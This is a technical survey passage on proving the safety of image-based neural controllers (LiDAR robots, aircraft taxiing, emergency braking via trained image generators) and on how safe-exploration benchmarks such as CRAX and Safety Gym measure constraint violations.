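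As long as a LiDAR beam hits the same wall, the distance it measures is a linear function of the robot's position. For example, if a wall stands at x = 10 and a beam points 60 degrees from the x-axis, the measured distance is (10 − x)/cos 60°, or 2(10 − x). The formula changes only when the beam passes a corner and hits a different wall. Sun and colleagues divide the floor into regions in which every beam keeps hitting the same wall, so in each region the whole LiDAR image is an exact linear function of position. With eight beams and ten corners, 80 dividing lines split the floor into at most 3,241 regions.

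A solver then checks for each pair of regions whether the policy could take the robot from one to the other in a single step. It tries combinations of active and inactive ReLU neurons and rules out those that contradict the image or the dynamics. The verifier marks every region that touches an obstacle as unsafe. It then marks every region from which the robot could enter an unsafe one, and repeats this until it finds no more. A robot that starts in any remaining region never hits an obstacle, however long it runs, which is a stronger result than a bound over several steps.

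However, the method works only if the scanner always faces the same way, the robot's dynamics are linear, and the map contains every obstacle. If the scanner turned, the beam angles would change, and the distances would no longer be linear functions of the state.

NNLander-VeriF applies a similar idea to a camera viewing a runway. According to Estornell and colleagues, it derives exact constraints on the image from a continuous range of camera positions, but the only change it allows is a rotation combined with a translation. That suits a runway, which is flat and rigid, so a single camera movement determines how all of it shifts in the image. Acrobot's arms move separately, so they need separate transformations.

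### Training a policy that is easier to bound

Unlike all these methods, set-based training changes the policy to make its bounds tighter. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robot-arm policies whose camera may shift slightly after installation, for instance because its mount warms up.

They represent sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that can be anything from −1 to 1. The two pixels that brighten together form a zonotope with one coefficient β, since x₁ = 0.5 + 0.1β and x₂ = 0.4 + 0.1β. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ cancels β and gives exactly 0.1, so zonotopes preserve shared causes much as linear bounds do.

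Bounds that pass through a large vision network become too loose to use. Huang and colleagues therefore leave that network unchanged and compress its output to 32 numbers. They measure how far sampled camera shifts move these numbers and place a zonotope of matching size around each training example. They pass the zonotope through only the small network that turns the 32 numbers into actions. Training minimises the usual imitation loss plus a penalty on the width of the output set.

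This gives no proof about the camera, because an unsampled shift may move the 32 numbers outside the zonotope. In tests, the fixed set covered between 76 and 100 per cent of groups of images, depending on the training run. Huang and colleagues therefore use conformal prediction for the final guarantee. In each of 200 calibration runs, they shift the camera randomly by up to 1 degree and 1 millimetre along each axis and measure the largest change in the robot's action. If a new run comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 99 per cent probability that its largest change will not exceed the 199th smallest of these 200 values.

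On a task that involves putting a bowl in a drawer, set-based training reduced this limit from 0.191 to 0.111 (medians of three training runs, in the units of the robot's commands). Training against deliberately chosen attacks gave 0.138, but one of its three policies completed fewer than the required 85 per cent of episodes. Set-based training also made the zonotopes much tighter: they were typically 16 times as wide as the largest deviation an attack could find, compared with more than 500 times for the other training methods.

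The improvement is clear on this task but modest elsewhere. In a separate comparison on ten tasks, only three of the policies trained with the set-based method met the 85 per cent requirement, compared with one of the policies trained without it. The limit also applies only to the difference between two actions, so it would be small even for a policy that reliably knocked the bowl off the table from every camera angle. It does not cover how that difference carries through later steps of the closed loop.

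### Effects that the image models leave out

An image that differs from the model in any pixel may lead to an action outside the computed bounds. The table shows which common visual effects each model includes.

| Image model | Lighting | Texture | Occlusion | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes (CARRL, CROP) | Faint changes | Faint changes | No | Actions in single frames, or total reward |
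| Moving layers (Estornell and colleagues) | Fixed | One fixed picture per object | Known objects in a fixed order | Several steps in a simulator |
| LiDAR distances (Sun and colleagues) | Irrelevant to ideal distances | Irrelevant to ideal distances | Nearest mapped obstacle | Unlimited time, with a fixed heading and a complete map |
| Runway geometry (NNLander-VeriF) | Fixed | Fixed | No | Images from one rotation and translation |
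| Small camera shifts (Huang and colleagues) | Fixed | Fixed | Only what the shift itself hides | Change in action, with 99 per cent probability |

DeepG can also handle changes in contrast (ψ) and brightness (φ) across a whole picture, which turn each pixel value p into ψp + φ, although Estornell and colleagues left these out of their experiments. A shadow is harder to handle because it darkens only part of the scene and its shape depends on the lamp and the arm. If the model fixes a background pixel at 1 and a shadow lowers it to 0.8, the real image is outside the bounds and the proof does not apply.

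The designer would have to anticipate a leaf on the lens or a person walking through the scene and give each its own layer. The layers also have a fixed order, so they can't represent an object that passes behind another and later in front of it. Laser scanners avoid most lighting problems, but a real scanner may receive no reflection from glass, and the exact distance formula has no term for that.

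Nobody can write such formulas for everything that a camera records outdoors. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) therefore replace the camera with a trained image generator. The generator can reproduce more of what a camera records, but the proof then depends on how closely the generated images match real ones.

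## Proving an aircraft taxi controller safe with a trained image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator for the simulated light aircraft that Julian and colleagues had steered off its runway. They connected the generator to the controller, which reduced the problem from 128 pixel inputs to four inputs. Existing tools could then prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the generator was allowed to produce.

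### The aircraft and its controller

Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A small network estimates both from a camera image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle φ:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side of the centre line and parallel to it, the rule steers 3.7 degrees back towards the line. The network learned from labelled images, without reinforcement learning. The proof uses only the trained weights, so it would also work for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

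The aircraft moves at v = 5 metres per second, and its front and back wheels are L = 5 metres apart. With angles in radians, its state after a time Δt is

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

The images come from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. The controller receives a cropped greyscale version of 8 by 16 pixels.

### Training the generator

The generator is half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator receives a state and random numbers, called latent variables, and outputs an image. The discriminator receives an image and a state and estimates the probability that the image comes from the training data. Training makes the discriminator better at telling real images from generated ones, and the generator better at producing images that the discriminator rates as likely to be real.

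Katz and colleagues used 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course. Two latent variables, each between −1 and 1, account for differences between images that the state doesn't capture, mainly the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

The best generator was too complex for the verification tools, so the researchers trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 neurons, to copy its output. When they instead trained the simple network directly as a GAN, it produced only images of the gaps between dashes, a common failure called mode collapse. A proof based on that generator would not have covered any image with a dash in view.

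### From cells to a proof

Connecting the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs (p, θ and the two latent variables). Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 128 by 128 cells, each spanning about 17 centimetres in p and half a degree in θ. For each cell, they used a verification tool to find the smallest and largest steering angles the network could produce from any state in the cell and any permitted latent values.

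For example, suppose the tool finds steering angles between −4.5 and −3.2 degrees for the cell with p between 4.98 and 5.16 metres and θ between 0 and 0.47 degrees. With a time step of one second, the equations of motion give a next p between 4.98 and 5.20 metres and a next θ between −4.5 and −2.7 degrees. This rectangle overlaps ten cells, and the verifier treats all ten as reachable.

The runway ends 10 metres from the centre line on each side. The verifier marks every cell beyond that as a failure, then works backwards to find the cells that might lead to one, as Sun and colleagues do for their LiDAR robot. An aircraft that starts in any remaining cell can never leave the runway. These cells cover the whole width of the runway when the heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells on the runway are near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no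 room to turn back.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the aircraft approaches the centre line. For any starting position on the runway and any initial heading error of up to 10 degrees, the computed reachable set shrinks to a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and then stops changing. That region is invariant, so the guarantee has no time limit, whereas Estornell and colleagues could bound Acrobot's behaviour for only a few steps.

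The verifier lets the latent variables change freely at every step. This is cautious, because it includes runs in which dashes appear and vanish at random. However, Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of each latent variable to between −0.8 and 0.8 after their first verification results revealed unrealistic images near the edges. This removed 36 per cent of the latent square, and the proof does not cover any realistic images that only the removed part could produce.

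### Measuring what the generator leaves out

To check how well the generator covers the real images, Katz and colleagues used a measure called recall. For each training image oᵢ, taken in state sᵢ, they computed the distance to the closest image that the generator G can produce for that state:

dᵢ = min over z of ‖G(z, sᵢ) − oᵢ‖

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. A distance of 1 could mean that a single pixel changes from black to white, or that all 128 pixels are wrong by about 0.09. Recall is the share of images whose distance is below a chosen limit.

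The copied network had clearly better recall than the one with mode collapse, and the copied network's worst image showed the edge of the runway at a slightly wrong angle. Recall is therefore useful for choosing between generators. But Katz and colleagues computed it on the training images, so it cannot reveal a condition missing from those images, such as snow.

### Joining several steps into one network

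*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two reasons why the bounds in this method are looser than they need to be. The verifier loses the link between the state and the steering angle, and it rounds the result up to whole cells after every step.

Cai and colleagues keep the link by adding the equations of motion to the network, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. They first tried α,β-CROWN, a successor of CROWN, but it failed because the early, loose bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They then combined an exact analysis of the network with a linear approximation of the motion and a bound on that approximation's error.

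To reduce the rounding, they unroll the loop by connecting copies of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion in a row. The verifier then rounds only once every few steps. It still has to check the steps in between, because the aircraft could leave the runway and return.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final region | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
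| Original method | 55 | 661 | not given |
| Joined, one step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Joined, two steps | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The original method's final region is 2.75 times as large as the one from two-step unrolling, but the second step made the calculation take 77 times as long. The extra precision matters when a proof is close to failing. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

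### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also verified a controller that must stop a car before it reaches a stationary vehicle. The controller estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, receives the exact speed and sets the braking force. One version uses convolutional layers and greyscale images, while the other adds transformer layers and uses colour images, which contain 24 times as many numbers as the runway images. A grid of 10,000 cells covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second.

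Rounding is a severe problem here. A car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second travels at most 1.5 centimetres in one 0.05-second step. That can be enough to enter the next cell, and the verifier must then assume that the car could be anywhere in that 60-centimetre cell. Repeating this extends the computed set to the obstacle. Unrolling two steps solved the problem for this cell, because the verifier tracked the falling speed through both steps before rounding.

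The table gives numbers of cells. The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 decisions per second, so the table follows the main text.

| Controller | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 decisions per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 per second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
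| Convolutional, 5 per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 per second | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

Controllers that make fewer decisions per second brake slightly worse but are much easier to verify, because the verifier rounds less often. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found the same for the aircraft. They could verify 90 per cent of its state space at one decision per second, 76 per cent at ten and none at 100. Their own method for continuous control reached 84 per cent by replacing the controller in each cell with a linear formula and an error margin. But verification tools could neither confirm nor refute the error margin in about 80 per cent of cells, so the result is not yet a proof.

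When the controllers made ten decisions per second, three-step unrolling took 374 GPU-hours for the convolutional controller and 3,609 for the transformer. Cai and colleagues warn that computing time could grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

The braking proofs also cover far less visual variation than the image size suggests. During training, the generator's four latent variables follow a standard normal distribution, but the verifier allows each one to vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw would put all four in that range about four times in a billion. The proofs therefore cover little more than one image for each distance.

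### Sampling the starting states

A grid over all starting states quickly becomes too large when the state has more than two or three variables. Ma and colleagues instead sample N starting states and verify each one separately, while still covering all the generator's latent values. They also add a margin ε for images that the generator does not reproduce exactly. From a set of possible states Sₜ, the next set is

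Sₜ₊₁ = {f(s, π(o)) : s is in Sₜ and ‖o − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε for some latent z}

where g is the generator. If every real image lies within ε of a generated one for the same state, these sets contain every state that the real system can reach. The proof is by induction, since each real image is among the images o that the formula allows.

Hoeffding's inequality then gives the bound from the first section. With confidence 1 − δ, the share of starting states that are safe for K steps is at least the verified fraction of the sample minus √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)). For 1,000 samples that all pass, at 99 per cent confidence, the subtracted term is 0.0515, so the guaranteed share is about 94.8 per cent.

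This bound is loose when every sample passes. If only 99.5 per cent of starting states could pass the check, the probability of 1,000 passes in a row would be 0.7 per cent. Such a run therefore shows with 99 per cent confidence that at least 99.5 per cent of starting states can pass. Ma and colleagues could have reported stronger guarantees for such cases without more computation.

### Training against the verifier's bounds

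Ma and colleagues also train the controller to be easier to verify. They start from a controller that already performs well and add a safety loss to its training:

(|upper bound| + |lower bound|)/(K − 1)

In lane following, these are bounds on the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane over K steps. If the vehicle could be anywhere from 0.3 metres left to 0.5 metres right of the centre, and K is 5, the loss is 0.2. Training can reduce the loss by making the controller steer closer to the centre or by changing the network to tighten the bounds. Training focuses on the starting states with the highest losses and gradually increases K.

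They tested this on the X-Plane taxi task, on lane following in the driving simulator CARLA, and on F1Tenth, a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. The generators produced 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images from the state and ten latent variables. All three controllers learned by imitating a conventional feedback controller. The 2026 conference version added a drone task, the only one that used reinforcement learning.

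In all three vehicle tasks, Ma and colleagues' controllers had higher guaranteed shares than controllers from three earlier safe-learning methods, with similar or better driving performance. One of those methods is called VSRL but is unrelated to the detector-based shield of the same name. Ma and colleagues plot the guaranteed shares against the number of steps K. With 2,000 sampled states and 95 per cent confidence, no curve can rise above 97.0 per cent.

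The safety limits in two of the tasks extend beyond the generator's training data. The X-Plane images show the aircraft up to 10 metres from the centre, but the limit is 12.5 metres. In CARLA, the images go up to 0.8 metres and the limit is 1 metre. A vehicle between these distances counts as safe, although the training data contains no images from there.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

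The latent variables of a GAN have no fixed meaning, so nobody can tell whether a range of −0.8 to 0.8 includes a low sun. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, from September 2026, uses physical quantities instead. In its colour version of the braking task, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The distance to the obstacle determines the shapes in the image, and the sun's altitude z changes brightness and colour by rescaling and shifting each channel h of the network's internal image:

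(1 + γ(z))h + β(z)

The verifier can bound this product easily, but the latent variable has little control over shapes such as shadows. The generator learns from CARLA images with known distances and sun altitudes, so it needs no discriminator. It has about 29,000 weights and trains in 30 seconds.

On new colour images, the new generator's typical pixel error was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for Cai and colleagues' GAN, which has 130 times as many weights. The comparison somewhat favours the new generator, which was given the correct sun altitude while the GAN used a fixed latent value. On the runway images, the new generator's error was 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the generator used by Katz and colleagues, even though the older generator's training data included the test images.

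The paper also presents a new verification procedure, which it applies to each cell of the braking grid:

1. Simulate 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latent values. A single crash marks the cell as unsafe.
2. Bound the reachable states step by step, until the car has certainly stopped or might have hit the obstacle.
3. Divide undecided cells into smaller ones and tighten the bounds.
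4. Unroll several steps together, as Cai and colleagues do.
5. Work backwards from the obstacle to find the states that could lead to a collision, and check whether the reachable states from step 2 avoid them.

The results are for 20 decisions per second.

| Cells | Greyscale GAN, Cai and colleagues | Greyscale GAN, new procedure | Colour world model, new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
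| Unsafe | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Undecided | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |

The greyscale calculation took 1,043 GPU-hours and decided every cell. Backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe, and unrolling proved only three more. The colour calculation had used 550 GPU-hours, and all but three of its undecided cells had yet to be analysed.

In about 31 per cent of the grid, no controller could stop the car in time, and these cells make up most of the unsafe ones. Full braking slows the car at 7.9 metres per second squared, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second.

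The part of the controller that sets the braking force was trained by reinforcement learning, so these proofs cover the kind of policy this report is about. The part that estimates distance was trained on labelled images. For the colour task, the researchers replaced the distance estimator's transformer layers with convolutional ones, which are easier to verify. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with a convolutional network and only 10 with a transformer of the original size, although the transformer's distance errors were less than half as large.

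The greyscale result uses the tiny latent range from Cai and colleagues, so the colour result is more informative about changes in lighting. The colour result covers every sun altitude and holds even if the sun jumps across the sky between two steps, but it does not cover rain, fog or another car in the scene. The paper also does not claim that its software is safe from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

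### Images the generator cannot produce

All these proofs apply to the generator's images. They carry over to the real camera only under the assumption that Ma and colleagues state explicitly. For every state s and every visual condition ω, some latent value z must satisfy

‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

where h(s, ω) is the real image. The generator may also produce images that no camera would record, since these only make the proof more cautious. But it must not miss any real one by more than ε.

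No finite set of test images can prove that every image the camera might take lies within ε of a generated image, just as no number of violation-free episodes can prove that a policy will always satisfy a hard constraint. If 10,000 randomly chosen test images all lie within ε of a generated image, up to about one image in 3,300 could still be an exception, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a camera that takes 20 images per second would record an exception about every three minutes on average. This estimate assumes that the aircraft will meet the same mix of conditions as in the tests.

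Samples could support stronger guarantees if there were a known limit on how fast the real image can change between them. But pixels can change abruptly at sharp edges, and nobody has a complete list of visual conditions to sample from.

Ma and colleagues tested the assumption by searching for the closest generated image to each image in a separate test set. The average squared error fell quickly as they increased the number of latent variables. This supports using a larger latent space, but a low average doesn't rule out a dangerously large error on a single image. If 999 images have an error of 0.001 and one has an error of 0.25, the average is only about 0.00125.

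A larger margin ε makes the assumption more plausible but the proof harder, because the controller must then be safe on more images. Julian and colleagues pushed the aircraft off the runway by changing each pixel by at most 0.028, so a proof with a margin that allows such changes would probably fail. The typical pixel error of Katz and colleagues' generator was larger, at 0.041 in the September 2026 comparison. That comparison used a fixed latent value, and the best latent value for each image would give a smaller error. Ordinary errors are also less harmful than deliberately chosen ones. Still, these figures give no reason to think that any margin is both large enough to cover the real images and small enough for a proof. Katz and colleagues' own proof uses no margin.

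*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* points out that the generator needs to match the camera only in what the controller responds to. An error in the colour of the sky does not matter if it leaves the steering unchanged. A margin based on differences in steering would therefore be more relevant than one based on differences in pixels. Engineers would still have to bound the worst-case difference in steering, and they would have to measure the margin again for every new controller.

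Tests on real images can support a probabilistic guarantee instead. If engineers record 228 randomly chosen runs and every image lies within ε of one generated for the same state, then with 99 per cent confidence the same will hold for at least 98 per cent of future runs under the same conditions. Together with the 94.8 per cent from the earlier example, this implies that at least 92.8 per cent of runs are safe, with an overall confidence of 98 per cent. The test requires the true state for every real image. For F1Tenth, Ma and colleagues labelled 400 photographs by hand and used them to adapt the generator. The aircraft and braking studies compared their generators only with images from simulators.

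## How safe exploration is measured when no violation is allowed

Every proof about a policy that acts on images assumes something about the camera or a trained network, so experiments have to supply part of the evidence for safety. Papers on safe exploration report five main quantities:

- **Violations over all of training:** the number of unsafe steps or episodes from the first update to the last.
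- **Violations by the final policy:** the same count after training has ended and the weights are fixed.
- **Average cost against a budget:** the mean total cost per episode, compared with a set limit.
- **Intervention rate:** the share of actions that a shield replaces.
- **Reward lost:** the difference from what an agent without safety constraints earns.

If the policy must never enter an unsafe state during training, the measure is the total number of violations over all of training, which must be zero. Hunt and colleagues reported no violations for VSRL in their four environments. Most other papers report an average cost, which can be low even when there are many violations.

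### Two training curves with the same final score

Suppose two methods each train for 1,000 episodes with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The table shows invented training curves for both.

| Episodes | Unsafe steps per episode, method A | Unsafe steps per episode, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 101 to 300 | Falls steadily from 100 to 20 | 20 |
| 301 to 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
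| Total unsafe steps | 36,000 | 20,000 |

Both final policies average 20 unsafe steps per episode, so both meet the budget and receive the same score. That score does not count the 22,000 violations in method A's first 300 episodes.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning, use a measure that tells these methods apart. They take the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget d at each point in training, average it over the whole of training and divide by d:

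cumulative violation = average over training of max(C − d, 0) / d

Here C is the average cost per episode at that point. Method A scores 0.58, which means that its excess over the budget averaged 58 per cent of the budget. Method B scores zero, although it committed 20,000 violations, because the measure ignores all cost within the budget. The measure also uses average cost, so if half the episodes cost 50 and the other half cost nothing, the average is 25 and the excess is zero.

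Real training curves show the same pattern. In CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, a simulated humanoid earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost whenever it breaks a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues measured cumulative violation for four constrained methods. All four ended training within the cost budget, but three had exceeded it along the way. P3O's average excess was larger than the budget. P3O also learned fastest on average across the benchmark's tasks, so comparing learning speed alone would have favoured the method with the most violations.

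### Interventions and lost reward

A low intervention rate can mean that the policy rarely proposes unsafe actions or that the shield rarely detects them, so the rate is informative only alongside an independent count of violations. UNISafe, for example, intervened far more often than the plain latent safety filter but had a third fewer failures.

Lost reward is also hard to interpret. In Humanoid Velocity, ordinary PPO earned a reward of 5,376 with a cost of 1,153. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for cost and raises it while the cost is over budget, earned 2,443 with a cost of 12. Part of the lost reward is unavoidable, because faster movement earns more and any safe policy must obey the speed limit. The rest may come from a poor training method.

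Ordinary training settings can affect results more than the safety mechanism does. In Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal among hazards, Tomilin and colleagues varied how far each PPO update may change the policy. Reducing this limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81, while its safety cost stayed at about 25. At the original limit, most of the lost reward would have seemed to result from the safety constraint.

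A policy can also be safe because it does almost nothing, so a useful comparison has to report task performance alongside violations. Spider Lift requires a six-legged robot to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. At the easiest level, a method called FOCOPS had a cost of 1.6, well within the budget, but a reward of only 0.4. P3O had a reward of 16.6 and a cost of 12.1.

### Design choices that decide what a score means

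Suppose a robot hits an obstacle at step 11 of a 100-step episode and stays pressed against it. This counts as one violation if the collision ends the episode and 90 if the episode continues.

Ending the episode can also encourage crashes. If the robot loses one point for each step until it reaches its goal, it loses only 11 points when it crashes at step 11, but 100 when it runs safely and never reaches the goal. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by freezing the scene after a violation, so the robot keeps losing points until time runs out.

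In CRAX, episodes continue after a violation but end if the humanoid falls. A humanoid that falls after 50 of 2,000 steps has little time to break the speed limit. This may explain why FOCOPS had a cost of only 3.1 in Humanoid Velocity, where its reward was less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's.

The score also depends on whether breaking the rule increases the reward. At the easiest level of two CRAX tasks, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, ordinary PPO stayed within the budget even though it ignores costs, so meeting the budget there doesn't show how well a method handles constraints. Point Circle is a better test because the robot gets the most reward by circling at a radius that takes it out of the permitted area. In a recorded run at the hardest level, PPO stayed outside that area for the whole episode.

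That run also shows that cost differs from the number of violations. PPO's average cost at this level was 99.4, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so each step outside the boundary apparently adds about 0.1 to the cost. A budget of 25 would then allow roughly 250 unsafe steps. In other tasks, the cost depends on how deep the robot goes into a hazard, so it is lower at the edge than in the middle.

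Discounting also changes what a cost constraint means, because later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 has less than 1 per cent of the weight of one at the start. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with discounting but report undiscounted costs, in which late violations count in full.

Measuring safety also requires a reliable way to detect violations. CRAX calculates costs from the simulator's exact positions and contacts, even when the policy receives only images, so the policy's perception errors do not distort the score. A checker that used the robot's own object detector would miss any collision with an obstacle that the detector failed to detect. Outside a simulator, an independent check needs extra equipment, such as an external motion-capture system.

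Finally, the violation count depends on when training is considered to start. LS3 needs recorded examples of violations before training begins, and its published violation rates exclude them. In one CRAX experiment, the agents learned without any constraint for half their training time before a safe method took over. On a physical robot, violations during that first half would also cause damage.

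### From Safety Gym to CRAX

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Simulated robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and they perceive their surroundings mainly through distance readings like those from a laser scanner. In the published experiments, constrained methods had to keep the average cost per episode below 25. Ray and colleagues also proposed reporting the average cost per step over all of training, which would have exposed method A in the invented example. However, the budget on expected cost became the usual test, and CRAX still uses a limit of 25.

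Ji, Zhang and colleagues extended Safety Gym in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which includes tasks where the agent receives only camera images. Every task in *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) uses images. Its agents see the 3D world of the video game Doom in first person and have to judge distances and anticipate what will happen next. Both benchmarks test whether an agent can recognise danger in an image, whereas Safety Gym's distance readings largely give the agent that information directly. But their usual scores are still average rewards and costs.

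CRAX has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. It runs simulation and training on the same GPU and reaches about a million steps per second on some tasks, at least 25 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained methods and ordinary PPO for 500 million steps each, with ten training runs per task.

The next table shows results for agents that received distance readings and exact measurements of their own movement instead of images. It covers the easiest level of each of the three tasks in which agents given images also learned something. In Point Goal, a robot drives from goal to goal among hazards.

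| Method | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: cost | Point Push: reward | Point Push: cost | Point Circle: reward | Point Circle: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | 64.5 | 227.7 | 127.0 | 45.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | 26.6 | 17.6 | 89.9 | 25.3 |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | 47.7 | 26.7 | 96.7 | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | 64.3 | 24.4 | 88.7 | 32.5 |

The constrained methods reduced costs considerably, and FOCOPS did so in Point Goal and Point Push with almost no loss of reward. But most of the costs are close to the limit of 25 because these methods maximize reward while allowing costs up to that limit. The benchmark classifies PPO-Lagrangian in Point Goal as safe, with a cost of 24.9, and FOCOPS as unsafe, with a cost of 25.1. This difference has no practical meaning, and both would fail under a hard constraint.

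### What agents learned from images in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues trained the four methods in the table again on colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Some agents received images from a camera on the robot, and others from a camera that showed the robot from outside. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, not even PPO, which had no constraint to satisfy.

On the other three tasks, every method earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with exact measurements, and even less with the outside camera. With the outside camera, no agent learned to push the block in Point Push. Using camera images also made the cost budget harder to meet, especially with the outside camera, and made results vary more between training runs. The constrained agents therefore earned less reward and still did not reliably stay within the budget.

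These results do not prove that such tasks cannot be learned from images. According to the published settings, each policy received a single image at a time, which does not show speed. The agents with exact measurements received the robot's joint speeds. In Humanoid Velocity, one of the five failures, the safety rule is a speed limit, so a policy with one still image cannot tell whether it is breaking the rule. Several consecutive images or a memory would remove this handicap. Since PPO failed as well, the five failures are evidence about how hard it is to learn from images in general, not about safety methods in particular.

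Such comparisons are less reliable when they are based on few training runs. Tomilin and colleagues repeated their experiments with exact measurements up to 20 times. The average 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent of the mean on either side with two runs, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20. Experiments on physical robots often have only three runs.

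### Methods that limit violations while learning from images

LS3 (Latent Space Safe Sets) keeps exploration close to what has already worked. It compresses each image into a latent state and learns a world model from recorded demonstrations and violations. It also trains a classifier to recognise the safe set, which is the latent states from which the robot has previously completed its task. At every step, LS3 simulates many action sequences and considers only those that probably end in the safe set and probably avoid violations on the way. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. The safe set grows as the robot succeeds from more states.

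Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 on three simulated tasks with ten training runs each. The table gives results for two of these tasks over all training episodes. SACfD starts from demonstrations and penalizes violations, and Recovery RL uses a separate policy to avoid them.

| Method | Reaching around an obstacle: violations | Reaching: success | Pushing three blocks: violations | Pushing: success |
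|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACfD | 14.6% | 50.2% | 3.3% | 42.5% |
| SACfD with Recovery RL | 14.2% | 47.3% | 5.4% | 46.6% |
| LS3 | 10.2% | 87.0% | 10.7% | 64.8% |

On the third task, steering a point around an obstacle, LS3 violated the constraint in 0.5 per cent of episodes. On the pushing task, it had the most violations of the three methods listed. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to its higher success rate, since an agent that rarely gets near the blocks cannot knock them off the table. That explanation is plausible, but about one in nine of LS3's pushing episodes still ended in a violation. LS3 also learned to route a cable around an obstacle with a physical surgical robot, and it violated the constraint less often than the comparison methods.

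LS3 has no safety guarantee. Its classifiers and world model are learned, and Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind safe sets no longer holds for practical approximations of them. The planner also limits the probability of a violation at each step, whereas the stated goal is to limit it over the whole episode. If steps were independent, a limit of 1 per cent per step would allow a violation in 63 per cent of 100-step episodes.

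*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) combines a Dreamer world model with constrained-MDP training. It reports almost zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including some where camera images are the only input. This is far below the budget of 25, but it is the agent's cost after learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists SafeDreamer among the algorithms that ensure safety only once training has converged and may violate constraints before then.

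*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) aims for safety throughout learning. It learns a probabilistic model of the dynamics, which gives a range of plausible outcomes for each action. It explores where the model is uncertain, but only with policies that stay within the cost budget for every plausible outcome. A theorem guarantees this under assumptions about how regular the dynamics are. A practical version works with camera images, but the guarantee does not cover it. Vignola and colleagues point out that practical methods such as ActSafe lose the original guarantee because they approximate the worst case over all plausible dynamics, which is generally intractable to compute.

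### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a policy that is already safe but performs poorly, for example one trained in a simulator. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act until continuing might exceed the budget, then hands control to the cautious one. It accepts an action a in state s at step t only if

cost so far + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d

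Here Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the cautious policy afterwards. It includes a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics.

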